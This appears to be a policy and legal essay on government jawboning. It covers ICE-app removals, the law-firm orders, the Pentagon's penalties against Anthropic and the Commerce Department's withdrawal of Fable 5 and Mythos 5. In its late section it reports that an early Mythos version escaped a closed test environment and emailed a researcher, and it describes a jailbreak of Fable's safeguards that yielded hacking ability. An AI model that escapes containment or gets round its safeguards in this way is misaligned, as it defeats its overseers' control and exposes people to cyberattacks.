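In October 2025 two officials made it much easier to trace removals to government pressure. Facebook had disabled "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", a group that Kassandra Rosado ran for people reporting Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) activity. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that this had happened "following outreach from" the Justice Department. She had earlier said that the department had demanded that Apple remove another tool, ICEBlock, "and Apple did so". Apple also removed Eyes Up, an app that Mark Hodges of Indiana used to archive users' videos of ICE operations. The Department of Homeland Security, then led by Kristi Noem, maintained that such apps were illegal and endangered officers.

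Hodges's company and Rosado sued Bondi and Noem in February 2026. Apple and Meta were not parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos*. In April, Judge Jorge Alonso of the federal court in Chicago found that the officials' "thinly veiled threats", a phrase from *Bantam Books*, had likely violated the First Amendment. Unlike the *Murthy* plaintiffs, who had complained about years of contact between many officials and several platforms, Rosado could point to one group, one removal and an attorney general who took credit for it. Calvert (2026), in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*, noted that Trump had condemned this kind of jawboning in an executive order on the first day of his term.

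The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars officials from taking any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Facebook or Apple over the group or the app. It also required the government's lawyers to send notice of the order to both companies and to the individual employees whom officials had contacted. In June the administration asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to MediaPost's *Trump Admin To Judge* (2026). In November the administration agreed to make the injunction permanent, according to *VICTORY*, an announcement by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the free-speech group whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs.

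The order does not require either company to restore anything. Apple had told Hodges that Eyes Up broke its guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content" and had rejected his appeal, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). In mid-November, people could still get Eyes Up from its own website and Google's store. The makers of ICEBlock are pursuing a separate lawsuit.

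### Law firms that settled and law firms that sued

AI labs' statements about risk are their own speech, so law firms may be a closer comparison than app stores or insurers. In March and April 2025, Trump issued executive orders against five large firms over clients, lawyers or causes he objected to. He directed agencies to suspend the lawyers' security clearances, limit their access to federal buildings and officials, and end government contracts with the firms and, where possible, with their clients.

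Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued. Four federal judges struck down the orders within a few months, and the government appealed. The fifth firm, Paul Weiss, promised $40 million of free legal work for causes it and the administration both supported, and Trump withdrew the order against it. Eight more firms made similar deals before Trump had issued orders against them. Together, the nine firms pledged $940 million of free legal work.

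That split fits the earlier prediction that companies hold back most while their standing is undecided. Four of the five firms with an order against them went to court. None of the eight that settled early sued, and they still had something to protect. But the firms also did different kinds of work. Paul Weiss's chairman, Brad Karp, told staff that even a court victory wouldn't have helped, because clients would still have seen the firm as unwelcome in Washington. Companies negotiating a merger need lawyers whom regulators will deal with, while a trial specialist such as Susman Godfrey depends less on regulators.

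The firms that sued have continued to oppose the administration in court. In June 2026 Perkins Coie wrote a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon on behalf of FIRE (2026) and four allied groups, including the Cato Institute. The brief relies on the rulings that the other three firms won. Suing and settling both had drawbacks. Perkins Coie told its judge that clients had started to leave soon after the order. Among the firms that settled, Paul Weiss lost several prominent partners, and Simpson Thacher reportedly lost a Microsoft case to Jenner & Block.

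Data on the profession as a whole suggest that large firms have retreated from opposing the administration. The *Washington Post* found in 2025 that they represented the challengers in about 15% of lawsuits against Trump's executive orders, compared with about 75% in a similar period of his first term. But challengers filed far more suits in 2025, so large firms might have taken a smaller share anyway. The figures also don't separate firms that settled from firms that only watched. More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie in April 2025, but none of the 20 largest by revenue did. Some had deals to protect and others may have had clients who objected, so their absence can't be attributed to fear alone.

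### How companies respond to pressure

In the cases about intermediaries, the company under pressure gave in and someone else sued. The wholesaler, the card networks, the insurers and the technology platforms all had little stake in the speech but a strong interest in good relations with officials. A brief by First Amendment scholars, which the Supreme Court quoted in the NRA case, argues that because intermediaries are "less invested in the speaker's message", they are an effective target for officials who can't easily reach the speaker.

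Lawsuits make this pattern look stronger than it is, however. If Visa had ignored Dart's letter, Backpage would have had nothing to sue over, so the court record omits most intermediaries that refused to comply. It also omits cases in which the intermediary complied and the speaker never learned why.

Companies that comply rarely say that an official made them do it. Visa denied under oath that it had felt threatened, and Apple cited its content guidelines. According to the NRA, the chairman of the insurance broker Lockton said in a "distraught" private phone call that the company would cut ties with the association to avoid "losing [its] license". Lockton announced the decision publicly the next day.

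An AI lab is both the company under pressure and the speaker, so there may be nobody else who can sue on its behalf. If the lab deletes a finding from its system card, the people most likely to notice are the employees who wrote the finding. They could object internally or go to the press, but they would risk their jobs, and if they sued, a court might not accept that the loss was theirs.

Winning in court doesn't necessarily undo the harm. The NRA won 9–0 but received no damages. Visa and Mastercard did not have to take Backpage back as a customer, and they had good reason not to, since federal authorities seized the site in 2018 for promoting prostitution. A company that expects to win without recovering what it lost may decide not to fight even an illegal threat.

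### Applying the factors to a delayed AI launch

In June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and no court has considered whether it had a real choice. Under the four factors, there are reasonable arguments both that the request was a threat and that it was not.

| Factor | Evidence of a threat | Evidence of an ordinary request |
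|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Officials had just penalized a rival, so they had no need to spell anything out | No public account quotes a threat, and the White House later said companies needed no permission |
| Authority | The commerce secretary, who had signed the directive against Anthropic, took part in the talks | The two offices that made the request can't license or fine a lab |
| How the recipient took it | OpenAI held back a finished product against its stated preference | OpenAI criticized the process openly and also gave technical reasons for a phased release |
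| Adverse consequences | An official had said that the directive came after Anthropic failed to pause its release | Officials also had a reported security flaw as a reason to act against Anthropic |

The evidence of a threat is somewhat stronger. Lloyd's could infer what would happen if it refused from what Vullo said about other insurers, while OpenAI could infer it from a penalty officials had just imposed on Anthropic. Officials can fairly reply that the model's hacking ability would have justified asking for a delay even if they had never penalized Anthropic, and that asking before issuing an order is the considerate way to regulate. If every request became a threat once the government had enforced a law against someone else, officials could hardly make requests.

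Even if a judge found coercion, OpenAI would still have to answer Jackson's question about speech. Officials wanted it to delay a product, and nothing public suggests they wanted to suppress its opinions or safety findings. FIRE and its allies have argued in the Anthropic case that a model's safeguards and answers are themselves protected expression. If courts accept that, an official who holds back a model starts to resemble the commission that held back paperbacks. The government would still have a strong argument that it delayed GPT-5.6 because of what the model could do to computer systems, not because of any view the model expressed. On the public evidence, officials probably pressured OpenAI, but a First Amendment claim over the delay would probably fail.

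That result could change if an official had told OpenAI that approval would come faster if the system card said less about hacking, or if its executives stopped criticizing the review. The official would be using power over a product to control speech, much as Vullo allegedly used power over insurance. A real security concern would not excuse this, just as Carry Guard's illegality didn't excuse Vullo. But to win, the lab would need a witness or a document, and it would have to be willing to use that evidence against officials who would soon review its next model.

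Most requests of this kind never reach a court, and nobody knows how many there are. Rosado had unusually clear evidence and still waited two months after filing suit to get a preliminary ruling. OpenAI's delay lasted about two weeks, so it would have ended before a judge ruled, and under *Murthy* the company would have had to show that officials were likely to pressure it again. The small number of jawboning lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how often officials apply pressure or how often companies give in.

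## Public disagreement: the Pentagon's penalties against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is unusually well documented. Officials seldom explain in writing why they punish a company, and companies that give in to pressure seldom admit it. But Anthropic refused a contract term, criticized the demand in public and then sued, so the court files contain the two sides' emails, an undisputed account of their decisive meeting, and the memo giving officials' reasons for the penalties. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether officials punished Anthropic for its public statements or for refusing the contract term.

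### A contract term and two exceptions

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could neither see nor block a prohibited use. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not regard them as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

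That fall the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. The company doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare and thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also argued that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

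On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a requirement for every Pentagon AI contract, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Both sides then argued in public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies in a January essay, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

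When they met on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said nothing about its models being insecure. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

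Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were beyond what AI could "safely and reliably do" and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" allow them.

### The penalties and the memo

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. In a post on X a little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", ordered the supply chain designation, and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company. Agencies with no part in the dispute complied quickly. The federal housing finance regulator ended all use of Anthropic's products, and the State Department told staff in a message "to cancel everything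 with Anthropic ASAP".

The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated March 2, the next business day. In it, Michael described a risk that had grown in four steps. Anthropic had insisted on restrictive terms and, he wrote, had claimed a right to approve operations. It had then used the talks for publicity and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, its leaders had questioned how the military was using Claude during active operations.

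The second and fourth steps are weaker than they first appear. The "approval role" came from a December meeting at which, in Michael's account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call in real time and get the company's authorization for any exception to one of its limits. By that account, Anthropic claimed a role in approving exceptions, not operations in general. The questioning was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and before the penalties Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation. Nobody has established whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or disapproved of the job itself. Either way, the memo cited a private question about a model's use as evidence of hostility, which could discourage even labs that never talk to reporters from asking such questions.

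Michael's main technical claim was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government stopped defending that claim after Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the military has deployed it. Government lawyers then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Pentagon rules assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating the contract.

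Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The test for retaliation

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, as its brief in the Washington appeal explains (Anthropic, 2026). The San Francisco case, before Judge Rita Lin, concerned section 3252, the military statute. The case before the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) concerned section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

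Both courts used much the same three-part retaliation test, introduced earlier, which requires protected speech, a seriously harmful official action, and proof that the speech caused it. When officials have more than one motive, the rule that Lin applied requires the company to show only that its speech was a substantial motivating factor. The government can still win, but it must then prove that it *would* have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it lawfully *could* have. Because the government has the burden of proof on this point, it loses if a judge thinks it only as likely as not that officials would have imposed the same penalties on a company that refused quietly.

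The government argued in San Francisco that Anthropic's statements were only a negotiating position. Lin disagreed because, in her view, the company was debating how the state should use a powerful technology. She cited *Vullo* to show that officials can't escape the First Amendment by targeting business relationships. The appeals court also accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that losing the Pentagon's business was a serious harm, so the two courts disagreed only about what caused the penalties.

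### The two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it 2–1 on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. *Reason* published the majority's reasoning on retaliation.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
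| Actions under review | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings, and the designation | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain |
| Years of tolerated advocacy | The Pentagon had tolerated the restrictions for years too | Advocacy can't have been the cause |
| Timing | Penalties came the day after Amodei's public criticism | Penalties came when negotiations broke down |
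| Officials' posts | Direct evidence of a motive to punish speech | Harsh language about a contract dispute |
| Continued talks | Officials wanted a deal as well as a public punishment | Talks continued after the January essay, so the essay wasn't the cause |
| Finding on retaliation | Criticism was a substantial motive | No causal link |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it was retaliation. Of the four judges, two rejected the retaliation claim, one accepted it and one left it open. Lin and Henderson both found that Hegseth had exceeded his statutory power, though under different laws.

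Lin thought section 3252 covered covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The majority read section 4713 more broadly. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in continued use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the May hearing, he and Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of the vendor might be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

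### Why they disagreed about the cause

The range of actions under review explains more of the split over motive than the different statutes do, because Hegseth made both designations at the same time and after the same quarrel. A disagreement over military contract terms is a plausible reason for the Pentagon to drop Claude, but a poor one for a housing regulator to do so, or for a company that sells boots to the Army to stop buying Anthropic's software. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Lin could consider those broader measures as evidence of a wish to punish, while the majority was judging only the narrowest one.

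The majority relied heavily on the Pentagon's past dealings with Anthropic. The company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon expanded its business with Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. This history is good evidence that officials didn't mind Anthropic's general views. It is weaker evidence of how they reacted to criticism of the Pentagon itself during a live dispute, which was new in 2026. Lin used the same history against the government, reasoning that officials had accepted the contract restrictions for two years, so the restrictions alone couldn't explain the sudden loss of trust. However, the Pentagon had since begun demanding that every AI company accept all lawful uses, which made the existing restrictions more important.

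The timing fits both accounts. Amodei's statement on February 26 was both a public criticism and the company's final refusal, and the penalties came a day later, on the date of the deadline. The ultimatum supports the majority's account. Two days before the statement, Hegseth threatened a designation and a government-wide ban, and he made them conditional on the contract term. He didn't ask Anthropic to stop speaking publicly. Lin answered that nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. That is true, but the negotiations were stalling at about the same time.

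Lin also argued that accepting the term would not have spared Anthropic the designation, because government lawyers later said the company might secretly alter its models regardless of the contract. This is one of her weaker points, because the lawyers were defending the designation months afterwards, whereas Hegseth had said at the time that Anthropic could avoid it by agreeing.

The posts contain evidence for both sides. Katsas emphasized Hegseth's complaint about "how not to do business" with the Pentagon and his demand for access for every lawful purpose. Lin emphasized "arrogance", "rhetoric" and "ideology". Trump and Hegseth both used the word "strong-arm", which she took to mean public pressure. Trump's post doesn't support that reading well, because in the same sentence he accuses Anthropic of forcing the military to obey its terms of service. But "radical left" and "woke" describe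 political opinions, and no contract term explains their use.

Michael's memo is harder to reconcile with the majority's conclusion, because it was an official justification rather than an outburst on social media, and it listed hostility in the press as one of the reasons the risk had become unacceptable. Lin somewhat overstated the role of publicity by calling it the principal reason, since the first two of the memo's four steps concern contract terms, but publicity could still have been a substantial motive.

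The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating with Anthropic if the company's public statements had been the problem. Lin thought the talks showed officials quietly seeking a deal while publicly punishing the company. The emails are also consistent with the designation being a bargaining tool, an explanation neither court adopted. If the Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions, it had reason to hurt Anthropic and then offer it a way back. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act fits this explanation too. If that explanation is right, the designation was neither a sincere security measure nor simply a penalty for speech.

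No lab is known to have refused the same term and said nothing in public, so the effect of publicity cannot be tested by direct comparison. On the available evidence, Anthropic probably would not have been penalized had it not refused, and the publicity probably made officials more willing to impose penalties or led them to impose harsher ones. Lin's finding that speech was a substantial motive is therefore more convincing than the majority's finding of no link at all. Her conclusion that the government would not have acted without the speech is less secure, because the ultimatum suggests that a quiet refusal might well have led to a designation anyway.

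Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin had underrated the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

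### Where the cases stand

Both rulings apply. Lin set aside Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, the section 3252 designation, and Trump's order as it applied to the agencies that had acted on it. The section 4713 designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. In early September the government told the Washington court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

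On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also objects that it had less chance to respond than the courts have required for suspected foreign terrorist organizations, and that the majority found no retaliatory intent despite the Pentagon's own words.

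The D.C. Circuit had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to do so. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also listed the case as ongoing in November, so the parties do not appear to have settled it. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction in San Francisco, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit, which would hear the appeal, does not appear to have ruled on her reasoning.

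### What a lab could learn from each ruling

Lin's ruling gives labs more legal protection but also more reason to fear retaliation. If she is right about the facts, officials tried to cripple a leading AI company partly because it criticized them. A lab that speaks out can expect a court to undo such penalties eventually, but not to prevent them. Lin first blocked the measures 27 days after Trump's post, and her final ruling took another five months. A lab could also still lose its contract, since she did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic.

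On the majority's account, by contrast, Anthropic was not penalized for its speech. A lab that believed this would worry about refusing a contract term but not about what it published. In the calculation set out earlier, speaking would add almost nothing to the chance of a sanction, so q would be close to zero.

That is unlikely to reassure company lawyers. The majority also showed that officials can use a lot of hostile language without a finding of retaliation, as long as they can point to a contract dispute. A lab that objects to a Pentagon term will nearly always be in such a dispute, so if officials then punish it, it will have trouble proving that they did so because of its public objections. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors might become more careful about publicizing disagreements with the department. They could still publish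 general essays, as Amodei did in January, but would have reason to go quiet once the department made a specific demand, which is when a warning about how the military plans to use a model would be most useful to the public.

At the San Francisco hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no answer.

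### What rival companies said and signed

Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that many other Pentagon suppliers had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. He had an interest in making Anthropic feel isolated, and his remark doesn't show whether the other suppliers didn't share the concerns or chose not to mention them.

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the military. OpenAI and the Pentagon described an agreed "safety layer". In a memo to staff that day, which The Information later published, Amodei called that layer "safety theater" and said much of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's messaging was "just straight up lies". He also told employees that officials disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump and had backed AI regulation. Amodei was writing as an angry competitor who had just lost a customer, so the memo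 is weak evidence about OpenAI's contract. It does show that he discussed the Pentagon very differently in private than in the courteous statement he had published a day earlier, although the penalties came between the two.

Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington appeal, including 149 former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians. One brief supported the government. None of Anthropic's main rivals filed in its own name, but employees of OpenAI and Google filed "in their personal capacities", and four technology trade associations filed jointly. This suggests that individuals and associations were more willing than the labs to oppose the Pentagon in this court, though the labs may have objected outside court. Companies often leave litigation to their trade associations for ordinary reasons, such as cost, and a lab may also see little benefit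 in helping a competitor.

### The evidence that others held back

Lin cited three groups as evidence that the penalties had frightened people beyond Anthropic's management. In the brief mentioned earlier, 38 employees of major AI companies predicted a chill on debate but didn't document one. By signing it, they publicly opposed an administration that has power over their employers, so the penalties didn't silence everyone. The brief doesn't show how many of their colleagues declined to sign, or why.

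The trade associations mostly described commercial damage, including ended contracts, frozen partnerships and products that companies had to redesign. Their members also worried that officials might penalize them in the same way without any prior "findings or process". After the ruling in Washington, one of the four associations, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now faced more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk. That uncertainty could make contractors cautious about what they say.

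More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to express what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. These are the company's own figures, though the government offered no evidence against them. They indicate how much the next lab that quarrels with the Pentagon could lose, but they don't show that any customer or rival has kept quiet because of the penalties.

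Anthropic kept speaking publicly. It sued, and in June Amodei published another essay calling for mandatory outside testing. The government told Lin that the company "continues to speak freely" and that its valuation had risen. She replied that her injunction had been protecting it for most of that time. Anthropic was also unlikely to show a chilling effect, because officials had already imposed the penalty that silence might have avoided. Other labs still had reason to fear that penalty, but Lin's order does not identify any specific warning or criticism that they withheld.

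## Warnings as grounds for restriction: the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department in June 2026 is a more direct test of whether official power discourages safety warnings than its dispute with the Pentagon, because it was about a danger in Anthropic's own product rather than how the government wanted to use Claude. Critics argued that Anthropic had provoked the department's order by warning so forcefully about its models. Officials said the reason was that Anthropic had learned of a specific weakness and dismissed it.

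### From the April warning to the June launch

On April 7 Anthropic announced that Mythos was too powerful for public release. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that in one test an early version escaped a closed environment, got onto the internet and emailed the researcher in charge. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It also gave them $100 million in usage credits, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

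*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved 111 more organizations for access, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off its access when officials asked. The White House says it first threatened export controls over this incident, while a source close to Anthropic says the company acted without any such threat. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before the next launch.

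On June 9 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards and was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which went to a small group of partners. Anthropic said at the launch that it probably couldn't make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The next day Amodei published the essay calling for mandatory outside testing. It described Mythos as the "emblematic example" of the threat from frontier models, according to Just Security.

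### The order and the shutdown

Amazon researchers testing Fable found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on the evening of June 11 or the next morning.

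An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. The two sources disagree about when the talks started, but the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline, which left time for both an ultimatum and hours of talks.

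The directive required a license before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick's letter gave little explanation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreign nationals and didn't identify any such use.

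### How the restrictions ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by June 14, but talks had reached an impasse two days later. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to an approved list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, while Fable 5 remained restricted. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

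On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

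### The government's case

Sacks gave the administration's version on X the weekend after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

Officials considered the flaw serious because Fable and Mythos share a model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they believed the jailbreak gave Fable's users the full hacking ability of Mythos. If so, anyone with a subscription could have used abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release in April. Officials had told the company that this launch would be the first test of the June 2 executive order.

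They were at least as critical of Anthropic's response. Axios' *They screwed us* quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking as saying that Anthropic's opening position was that "this is not a real issue". Another source told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". The complaint is reasonable in principle, because a company that earns money from a model has an obvious motive to call its flaws minor, and a short pause does little harm compared with a successful attack on a bank.

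The government has published little to support its view of the flaw. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. He said CAISI does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). But Lutnick signed the directive about a day after Jassy's call, so any evaluation of Amazon's findings must have been quick. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but it couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

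### Anthropic's reply

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the demonstration it had reviewed involved "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" that other public models could find without any bypass. It objected that such a finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law.

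After further tests, Anthropic reported on June 30 that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, an outside security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

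Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be an important concession, since CAISI is part of the department that issued the order. But Anthropic is the only public source for this claim, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, didn't mention that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited. The company disclosed this on June 30. Every other model it tried produced the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so the disclosure doesn't undermine its argument that Fable added little danger. Still, people who read only the first statement would have thought that the model had merely found flaws. The June 30 post described the episode as routine defensive work, but Anthropic's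 later list of restricted uses included exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable was supposed to block. Haste may explain the omission, since the company wrote its first statement within hours and promised more details, but the statement still fell short of the standard of completeness set out earlier.

Anthropic's claim that it had "explicit approval" from the government to launch is harder to assess. A source close to the company told Axios only that officials had received several notices of the launch and hadn't objected. Not objecting is different from approving, and no published document settles which happened. Approval on June 9 also wouldn't have covered evidence that arrived on June 11. Still, the charge of recklessness is harder to sustain because Anthropic says the US government was among those that had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch.

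The deadline may explain the dispute over whether Amodei refused to act. Anthropic's side says the company never refused to fix anything, while Sacks says it refused to fix *or* withdraw. Anthropic could hardly have built and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so the company would have seen an offer to work on the problem while leaving Fable online as cooperation, while the government would have seen it as refusal. The available evidence about the danger itself favors Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company or people it consulted.

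### Did the warnings invite the order?

LeCun attributed the order to fear mongering by Amodei, writing, "One reaps what one sows." Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington". Thierer didn't think this justified the order, which he called a significant escalation in the politicization of AI. In October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favor it. However, in his account of the order, he mentions only the jailbreak and Amodei's response.

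The June 10 essay can't have started the push for controls. Officials say they had threatened controls a couple of weeks earlier, and the NSA reportedly wanted them before Fable's launch on June 9. Amodei had asked for qualified outside testers and a legal process, but the government acted through a confidential letter to one company.

The April announcement is a more plausible cause. It helped make Mythos a matter of national security, and Bessent was leading the administration's response to the model when Jassy called. An official told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level, and that any future model reaching it would have to go through the government. EFF, a digital-rights group that supports Anthropic in the Pentagon case, argues that the company added to public anxiety by calling Mythos too dangerous to release, and that models with similar hacking abilities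 faced no export controls.

Officials had evidence of what Mythos could do besides Anthropic's warnings. Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use it in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI's experience also suggests that a model's abilities mattered more than its developer's warnings. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 and hadn't announced that the model was too dangerous for the public, but the White House still asked it to limit the release. Anthropic's strongest models would probably have attracted official attention even if the company had described Mythos more blandly.

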